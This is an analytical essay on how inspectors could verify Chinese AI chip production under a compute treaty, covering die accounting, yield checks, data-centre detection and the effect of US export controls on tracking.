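A chip factory could admit inspectors but report fewer chips than it makes. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that governments declare how much nuclear material they have and where they keep it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then check these accounts with measurements, surveillance and reviews of each plant's layout.

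The accounts take the form of a material balance. Inspectors add what came in to the opening stock, subtract what went out and what remains, and ask the operator to explain any difference. A chip fab's balance could count every die printed on a wafer, working or not:

unexplained dies = opening stock + (wafers started × dies per wafer) − good dies shipped − dies destroyed − closing stock

Wafers are easy to count because they normally carry engraved serial numbers and travel around the fab in boxes of 25. If production takes eight months, a fab starting 5,000 wafers a month has about 40,000 in progress, which would fill 1,600 boxes.

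Knowing how many of the dies work is harder. About 143 dies of 400 mm², the size used in the Ascend 950, fit on a wafer, so this fab prints 715,000 a month. If inspectors know the yield only to within 5 percentage points, they can't tell whether about 36,000 of those dies work. That is enough for 18,000 two-die chips, or roughly 9,000 H100e before packaging losses. If the fab's yield rose from 35% to 40% as the process matured, it could keep reporting 35% and secretly ship the extra dies without hiding any wafers.

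Inspectors could improve their estimate of the yield by testing a random sample of dies. A sample of about 9,000, or some 60 wafers' worth, would narrow the error to 1 percentage point, though they would need more if defects were concentrated on certain wafers. That error would still amount to 1,800 H100e a month. To keep it below the 16 H100e limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would have to know the yield to within 0.009 percentage points. They couldn't estimate it that precisely, so they would have to count the working chips.

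Dies are easier to account for than much nuclear material because they are separate objects, and an honest count can be exactly right. Nuclear plants that process liquids and powders always have some measurement error, so a little material can seem to be missing even when nobody has cheated.

### Counting the good dies and destroying the bad ones

Before a wafer is cut up, a machine normally touches each die with fine needles, runs electrical tests and records which dies pass. With access to these records, inspectors could count the good dies instead of estimating the number.

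The operator controls the test and could make it fail good dies, then recover them from the scrap. Inspectors can prevent this by watching the fab crush every die that doesn't enter the declared stock, so that the fab gains nothing by calling a good die bad. Scher and colleagues propose a similar rule for finished chips, under which a defective chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction. For dies, the rule would also have to cover partly faulty ones, which Huawei may still be able to use.

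Inspectors could retest some rejects before the fab destroys them. If the fab reports a yield of 35% when it is really 40%, 5 in every 65 supposed rejects work. Retesting 38 of them at random would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. A single working die could be an honest mistake, so inspectors would want to retest several hundred. If the fab had already removed the good dies, the scrap would be about 36,000 dies short. The fab could make up the difference with rejects from undeclared wafers, so inspectors would also need to check the wafers' serial numbers.

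The table shows how much each step could help. The errors are illustrative.

| What inspectors know | Error | Unexplained dies a month | H100e before packaging losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers started and a rough yield | 5 percentage points | 36,000 | 9,000 |
| Wafers started and yield from a tested sample | 1 percentage point | 7,200 | 1,800 |
| Good dies counted at test | 0.1% of dies printed | 700 | 180 |
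| Good dies counted and rejects destroyed under supervision | 0.01% of dies printed | 70 | 18 |

Inspectors would also have to watch every exit from the fab. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a wafer bridge, an automated overhead track, connected two SMIC fabs, only one of which was on the Entity List. An inspector who checked only one building's doors would miss any wafers that left by the bridge, so the count would have to cover both fabs.

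SMIC could also declare Ascend wafers as phone wafers, since it makes both on the same processes. Inspectors could catch this by looking at the finished wafers, because a wafer holds about 450 phone dies of 140 mm², compared with 143 Ascend dies.

### Checks at packaging and memory plants

Hidden dies are of little use until someone packages them, so inspectors could do a second count at the packaging plants. As at the fab, a plant could hide output by understating its yield. At a yield of 35%, the example fab makes 250,000 good dies a month, enough for 125,000 two-die chips. A packager that understated its yield by 5 percentage points could keep about 6,000 chips a month, or 3,000 H100e, so inspectors would have to watch it destroy failed packages too. They would also have to look for undeclared packaging plants, which can be smaller than fabs.

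Memory gives inspectors an independent check on the chip count because other factories make it. If the 18,000 hidden chips were Ascend 950DTs, they would need about 72,000 stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Inspectors who tracked every stack made by CXMT and XMC could find that some were missing. They would also have to watch the memory plant that Li says Huawei is planning with SwaySure, in case it starts making HBM. But the check would be much weaker for the 950PR, which probably has no HBM.

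Inspectors could miss far more chips in old stock than through a month's errors. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies that year for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs. They expected Huawei to finish only 805,000 Ascends because it was short of memory. Those figures imply about a million leftover dies, not counting any made by TSMC. The example fab would need more than two years to hide that many by misreporting its yield by 5 percentage points.

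Inspectors would need the fab's old test records as well as its current ones. Similarly, after South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, IAEA inspectors used old operating records to check how much enriched uranium it had produced. SMIC's records would be useful only if they were complete and unaltered.

### Other ways to catch a false count

Inspectors can estimate a fab's maximum output without trusting its production records. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests using the fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines. If one immersion machine can handle about 2,900 advanced wafers a month, a fab with two could process 5,800. If it declared 5,000, the other 800 could contain 40,000 working dies at a yield of 35%, more than the 36,000 that the yield error leaves unresolved. A machine count would expose a fab that made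 twice as much as it declared, but not one that made 10% more.

Continuous monitoring could narrow the gap. Cameras could record wafers entering and leaving the lithography machines, and tamper-proof counters could log each exposure. If each wafer needs 50 exposures, processing 5,000 wafers a month takes 250,000 exposures. The logged total wouldn't match this figure exactly, because engineers sometimes strip a bad layer of resist and expose the wafer again. Scher and Thiergart think fab inspections with cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits could begin within a year. They stress that their time estimates are preliminary and assume worldwide political will comparable to the American response to the 9/11 attacks.

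A register of chipmaking machines would make it harder to equip a secret fab. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend tracking equipment as well as chips, especially if an agreement is meant to control smaller clusters. The register would have to record each machine's location after delivery because, as Patel and colleagues noted in 2024, a company can send a machine to a warehouse and later move it into any fab. It would also have to include machines from Chinese toolmakers and machines already in the country. Tracking materials and parts would be harder. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the raw materials are specific enough to AI chips to be worth tracking.

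Probe cards, the parts that touch each die during testing, wear out, so their sales could give inspectors a rough idea of how many dies a company tests. But inspectors would need to know who bought the cards, and suppliers' accounts may leave out the customer's name. The research firm Kharon looked at MaxOne, a Chinese maker of probe cards. For three years, more than a third of MaxOne's sales went to a chip designer that it called only "Company B". Kharon suspects that Huawei is behind this and similar cases.

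Inspectors could also use random teardowns to detect chips from undeclared fabs. They would take chips from data centres, open them and compare the dies with the declared fabs' records. A die from an undeclared fab would have no matching record, and its structure might show that it came from an undeclared process. But inspectors would miss chips that never reached a data centre they could visit. Without an agreement, China may resist even independent teardowns. According to American Affairs, it put TechInsights on its Unreliable Entities List for reporting on Huawei chips made by TSMC.

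Whistleblowers could expose a fraud even if the records looked perfect. To hide good dies, a fab needs help from people who run the tests, handle the scrap or move the dies, and any of them might talk. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying for information, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. Three whistleblowers received $83 million in a 2016 case over Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money. Engineers at SMIC would probably take a much greater risk by speaking out. American Affairs reports that China's semiconductor industry association advised its members in 2024 to be careful when discussing the industry with foreigners. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that a government could stop employees from contacting inspectors, and suggest regular face-to-face interviews as a partial remedy.

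If none of this worked, an agreement could halt production at fabs that inspectors couldn't track. Scher and colleagues also consider banning all new AI chips if monitoring isn't feasible. An idle fab is easier to verify than a busy one, because its lithography machines stop and it needs few new wafers. But if the ban covered only AI chips, SMIC's advanced lines would keep running to make phone chips, and inspectors would still have to check their output. Closing the advanced lines would solve that problem, but Huawei would lose its supply of phone processors.

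### Data centres as a second layer

Inspectors could still find chips missed by the count by searching for hidden data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten discuss a classifier by Joshua Clymer for detecting data centres, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). A 10 MW site can run about 10,000 H100s. Four small sites are too few to set a firm detection limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

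Cooling equipment helps explain the difference. A 10 MW site usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a 2,000 m² building. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower. A 1 MW data centre can use air-cooled chillers like those on hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container.

If an Ascend 950 needs as much electricity as an H100, the 18,000 chips in the example would draw about 18 MW. The classifier would probably find them if they were all at one site, but not if their owner divided them among 20 sites of less than 1 MW each. Scher and Thiergart expect such sites could still train a model together. A government could also hide a larger site underground or, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, release its heat into a large body of water. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out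 that sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e could go undetected if someone actively concealed them.

They also argue that inspectors who can track all new chips need to search for hidden data centres only when an agreement begins. But if the count at the fab is imperfect, some new chips could go uncounted every month, and inspectors would have to keep searching for as long as the agreement lasted.

### Would a government let the inspectors in?

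Governments have accepted inspections at very sensitive sites. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union could monitor the gates of certain former missile plants for 13 years. Inspectors could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and sometimes X-ray them, but Scher and colleagues note that they could not go inside the plants. Checking only large vehicles at the gates would not be enough at a chip factory, because a 400 mm² die weighs about 0.7 grams, so 36,000 of them would weigh about 25 kg and fit in a suitcase.

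Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are a closer precedent because they cover factories that produce toxic chemicals and their ingredients. Inspectors tour the plant, agree on a plan, examine the equipment and review the records. Members that suspect a violation can also request a short-notice challenge inspection. The IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities and uses over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Similar seals could protect boxes of finished wafers or bins of rejected dies between visits.

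Baker found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, but weaker ones had missed serious violations. The IAEA's older system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Even a perfect count at SMIC's declared fabs would miss chips made at undeclared ones, so inspectors would still need to look for those.

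The stronger nuclear verification systems developed gradually. Inspectors covered research reactors before they covered every nuclear facility in a country, and intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. A chip agreement could begin by counting wafers and machines, then add test results and supervised scrapping. However, Baker warned in 2023 that governments would probably accept less costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a lower priority.

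Trade secrets may be a greater obstacle at a chip factory than at a missile plant, because chipmakers compete for customers. But inspectors can count SMIC's dies without knowing how it etches transistors. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors access only to what they need. At a fab, inspectors could see only how many dies passed or failed, while the operator covered screens that displayed process settings.

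Inspectors could calculate SMIC's yield by dividing the number of good dies by the number printed, so SMIC couldn't keep it secret from them. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China would also carry out their own checks on each other, so American officials would probably learn the yield, which they could use to judge how well export controls were working.

China would want similar access to TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, whose political status complicates any treaty. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI chips. TSMC would then have to let Chinese officials learn its yields too.

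## Do export controls make Chinese chips easier or harder to track?

US export controls probably reduce the number of AI chips China makes, but they also mean that foreign companies have records of a smaller share of the chips it uses. Inspectors can count chips more easily when only a few places make them, which is one reason to restrict chipmaking equipment. But a country that can't buy foreign chips has more reason to make its own, and foreign sellers have no records of those.

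The United States restricts sales to China of finished chips, such as Nvidia's, and of the machines, memory and foundry services that Huawei needs to make Ascends. The argument that controls help tracking is mostly about machines and memory, while the argument that they hurt it is mostly about finished chips. A government could accept both arguments and allow sales of finished chips to China while restricting chipmaking machines.

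### Who supplies China's AI chips?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in an interview quoted in *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) that the company had about 95% of China's market for advanced AI chips before the controls. Bernstein analysts put its share at 66% in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware. Huang has since said that the share "dropped to zero".

Shipment figures for 2026 don't support Huang's figure of zero. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) reports that the market research firm IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia AI chips shipped to China in the first half of the year, 34% of the total and 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up 86%, for a 28% share. Huang may have meant only the advanced data-centre chips that Nvidia needs a licence to sell, while IDC may also have counted weaker products.

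Huawei's Eric Xu said in September that Ascend chips were already outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). This could be true if Huawei overtook Nvidia over the summer, but Xu was relying on Huawei's own data.

Beijing now limits Nvidia's sales as well. In January 2026, the United States began considering licences for the H200, a chip with about the same computing power as the H100 but faster memory. It approved sales to ten Chinese companies. By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to two people cited by Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

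Nvidia then stopped shipping these chips to China without saying why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to 25 October, about 2% of its reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion.

The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with those sales. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would pay for only 80,000 H200s. Nvidia may have sold the rest earlier or may still own them, or Reuters' sources may be wrong. Nvidia's accounts could show which explanation is correct.

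### How controls keep the count small

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), makes a strong case that controls are holding Huawei back. McGuire estimates that even if Huawei made 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, its total computing output would fall from 4% to 2% of Nvidia's, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. Making a hundred times as many chips by 2027 would still leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI puts the 2026 figure below 4%.

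When output is smaller, the same percentage error in counting misses fewer chips. A 1% undercount of Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) would miss 8,800. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could make 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited memory. Those would provide about 4 million H100e, and a 1% undercount would miss 40,000. Controls may therefore reduce the amount China could hide by a factor of four or five. But even 8,800 H100e is 550 times the limit for an unmonitored cluster in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

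The controls also gave Chinese companies reasons to hide what their fabs were doing. Industry sources told CSIS that two chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, legally bought American machines after saying they would make only older types of chips and had no ties to Huawei. In early 2025, they and a Huawei fab in Dongguan reportedly finished transferring unused machines to SMIC's most advanced plant, so the original sales records no longer show where those machines are.

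### How bans push chips out of sight

Nvidia's public argument is commercial. Huang says US policy has "largely backfired" by giving up a huge market, and he wants Nvidia to compete in China while the government protects national security. Whether Nvidia sells in China also matters for verification, because its chips leave records outside the country.

An Ascend made entirely in China leaves none of the records abroad that a licensed Nvidia H200 does. For the H200, TSMC makes the die, Nvidia records the sale and the US licence names an approved buyer. Under the 2026 arrangement, the chips also had to enter the United States, where importers paid a 25% tariff, before going to China. US rules also required buyers to use the chips in China.

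Bans can also turn recorded sales into smuggling. Nvidia legally sold China the A800 and H800, slightly weakened versions of its best chips, until the United States banned them in October 2023. While they were available, there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling, according to reporting by The Information that CSIS cites. By early 2024, large smuggling operations were under way. The ban is a likely cause, although demand for AI chips was also growing quickly.

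Restrictions on Nvidia have helped Huawei find customers too. Huawei forecasts $12 billion in AI chip revenue for 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, based on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Tom's Hardware attributes much of the demand to DeepSeek's V4 model, which DeepSeek optimised for Huawei's Ascend chips and software. DeepSeek gave early access to the model to Huawei but not to Nvidia or AMD.

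Software could make this shift last. Google took two to three years to move much of its own AI work away from software built around Nvidia's chips, according to CSIS. A Chinese developer that has spent years adapting its programs to Ascend may not switch back when a ban ends.

Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American technology policy group, supports strict controls but accepts part of this argument. Rasser told The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that a technologically independent China "poses a greater risk of strategic surprise", but thinks it is unrealistic to expect China to depend on Western technology indefinitely.

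### How good are the records of foreign chips?

Nvidia's records show a chip's first buyer more reliably than its current location. IFP, an American think tank, wrote in 2025 that the United States had no effective oversight of where AI chips went after export. According to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026), Huang told a Senate committee in December 2026 that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips.

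Smugglers have faked the evidence that inspectors rely on. In one scheme described by CSIS, they copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other servers before an inspection, so an inspector who checked only the labels would have found every machine in its declared place. In another case, the company Luxuriate Your Life reportedly bought $390 million worth of servers with banned Nvidia chips and sent them to Malaysia for delivery to Chinese customers. The sellers' accounts would have shown a real purchase but named the wrong owner, much like TSMC's records of Sophgo's order.

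IFP recommends checking a chip's location by timing its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, then measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because a poor connection can also cause a delay.

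James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief that Nvidia had reportedly built such a capability. The United States could make it a condition of selling chips to China, but has no similar influence over Ascend because Huawei doesn't need an American licence to sell its own chips to Chinese customers.

Legal sales would therefore help tracking most if they came with location checks. Without those checks, a sale to an approved Chinese company gives inspectors a good place to start looking, but the company could still move the chips.

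### How much of China's effort did the controls cause?

China was funding a domestic chip industry well before the United States restricted AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, estimates government support at well over $150 billion from 2014 to 2030. The programme began five years before the United States added Huawei to the Entity List.

Beijing was also creating demand for domestic products before the 2022 export controls. Under a policy known as 3-5-2, the Communist Party told government agencies and many state-owned companies to stop using foreign technology within three years. CSIS says that in 2020 Huawei was preparing to benefit from this policy with an Ascend chip made by TSMC. The US rule that cut Huawei off from TSMC delayed those plans, and Nvidia gained sales. In that case, a control on manufacturing kept Chinese buyers using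 chips that were better documented outside China.

But if Huang's 95% figure is right, private companies overwhelmingly chose Nvidia while they could still buy its best chips, despite years of state support for domestic suppliers. The controls probably did less to start China's investment than to give Huawei large customers it would otherwise have struggled to win.

Export controls may also have sped up spending on chipmaking equipment. The Cipher Brief reports that this spending rose by more than 53% in early 2025, while overall investment in China's chip industry fell slightly. Companies expecting further restrictions had good reason to buy equipment early, but the figures don't separate these purchases from the expansion Beijing already wanted.

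Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that a network of more than 2,000 companies was working towards 70% self-sufficiency across the chip industry by 2028. Rasser thinks China could meet that deadline for older chips and packaging but not for advanced AI chips. The target shows that Chinese industry is firmly committed to replacing foreign suppliers, and lifting the ban on Nvidia's chips now probably wouldn't change that.

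### Would more Nvidia chips mean fewer Ascends?

In the short run, Huawei could probably still sell every Ascend it makes if Beijing admitted the 600,000 Nvidia H200s reportedly in Hong Kong, because memory limits Huawei's production and it already has more orders than it can fill. The H200s would give China computing power equal to about 600,000 H100 equivalents, or two-thirds of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's 2026 output.

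Prices support this view. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. Reuters also reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker but comply with US export rules. At list prices, the cards would cost over $35 billion, nearly three times Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for the year. These companies seem to want Nvidia's products as well as Huawei's.

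McGuire also expects American chips to add to China's supply. Three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than its own chipmakers could produce in any single year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Inspectors would have had foreign records for the H200s, but they would still have had to count the Ascends. The share of China's chips with foreign records would have risen, but the number without them would have fallen little or not at all.

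McGuire thought Beijing's earlier refusal to import the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, was almost certainly a bargaining tactic to obtain better ones. That explanation is less convincing now, because in 2026 Beijing also held back imports of the much stronger H200. It could still be holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. But The Information reported in July that officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training and wanted them to favour Chinese chips for running finished models, which is also consistent with protecting Huawei's market.

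This evidence comes mainly from unnamed sources, because China's industry ministry and planning agency did not respond to Reuters' questions. If the reports are right, Washington can't restore Nvidia's old position just by lifting its restrictions. Beijing would decide how many foreign chips to admit, and could reserve enough demand for Huawei to keep growing.

The answer could change once CXMT makes enough memory. Huawei would then be limited more by its customers' orders and SMIC's capacity, so each Nvidia sale would be more likely to replace an Ascend sale. By then, though, more Chinese software would run well on Ascend, and Beijing would have less need for Nvidia's chips.

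### How long could controls hold China back?

Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Sanders thinks China will probably build a fully domestic AI chip industry eventually. Both could be right, because China could stop relying on foreign suppliers while its chips remained worse than Nvidia's. Whether China relies on foreign suppliers matters more for tracking than how good its chips are.

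Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS report, argues that controls can "slow and disrupt" China's efforts but can't stop them, and that even extremely strict controls are unlikely to give the United States an AI lead of more than a year or two. On this view, controls give governments time to agree on inspections while Huawei's output is still fairly small. They don't replace inspections, and Huawei's stock of finished chips grows every year that governments wait.

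The same stock also becomes more useful as algorithms improve. CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate that better algorithms each year triple what developers can do with the same computing power. China could keep about 14,000 H100e hidden by leaving out 1% of its recent Ascends. If algorithms improve at the estimated rate, those chips could after two years do work that would have taken 126,000 H100e at the start. A limit on hidden chips that seemed safe when governments signed an agreement might soon be too high.

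Allen's least favoured option is a strict policy with large loopholes and weak enforcement. It would also be bad for tracking, because Chinese companies would still have a reason to order Ascends, and smugglers would supply them with Nvidia chips recorded under someone else's name.
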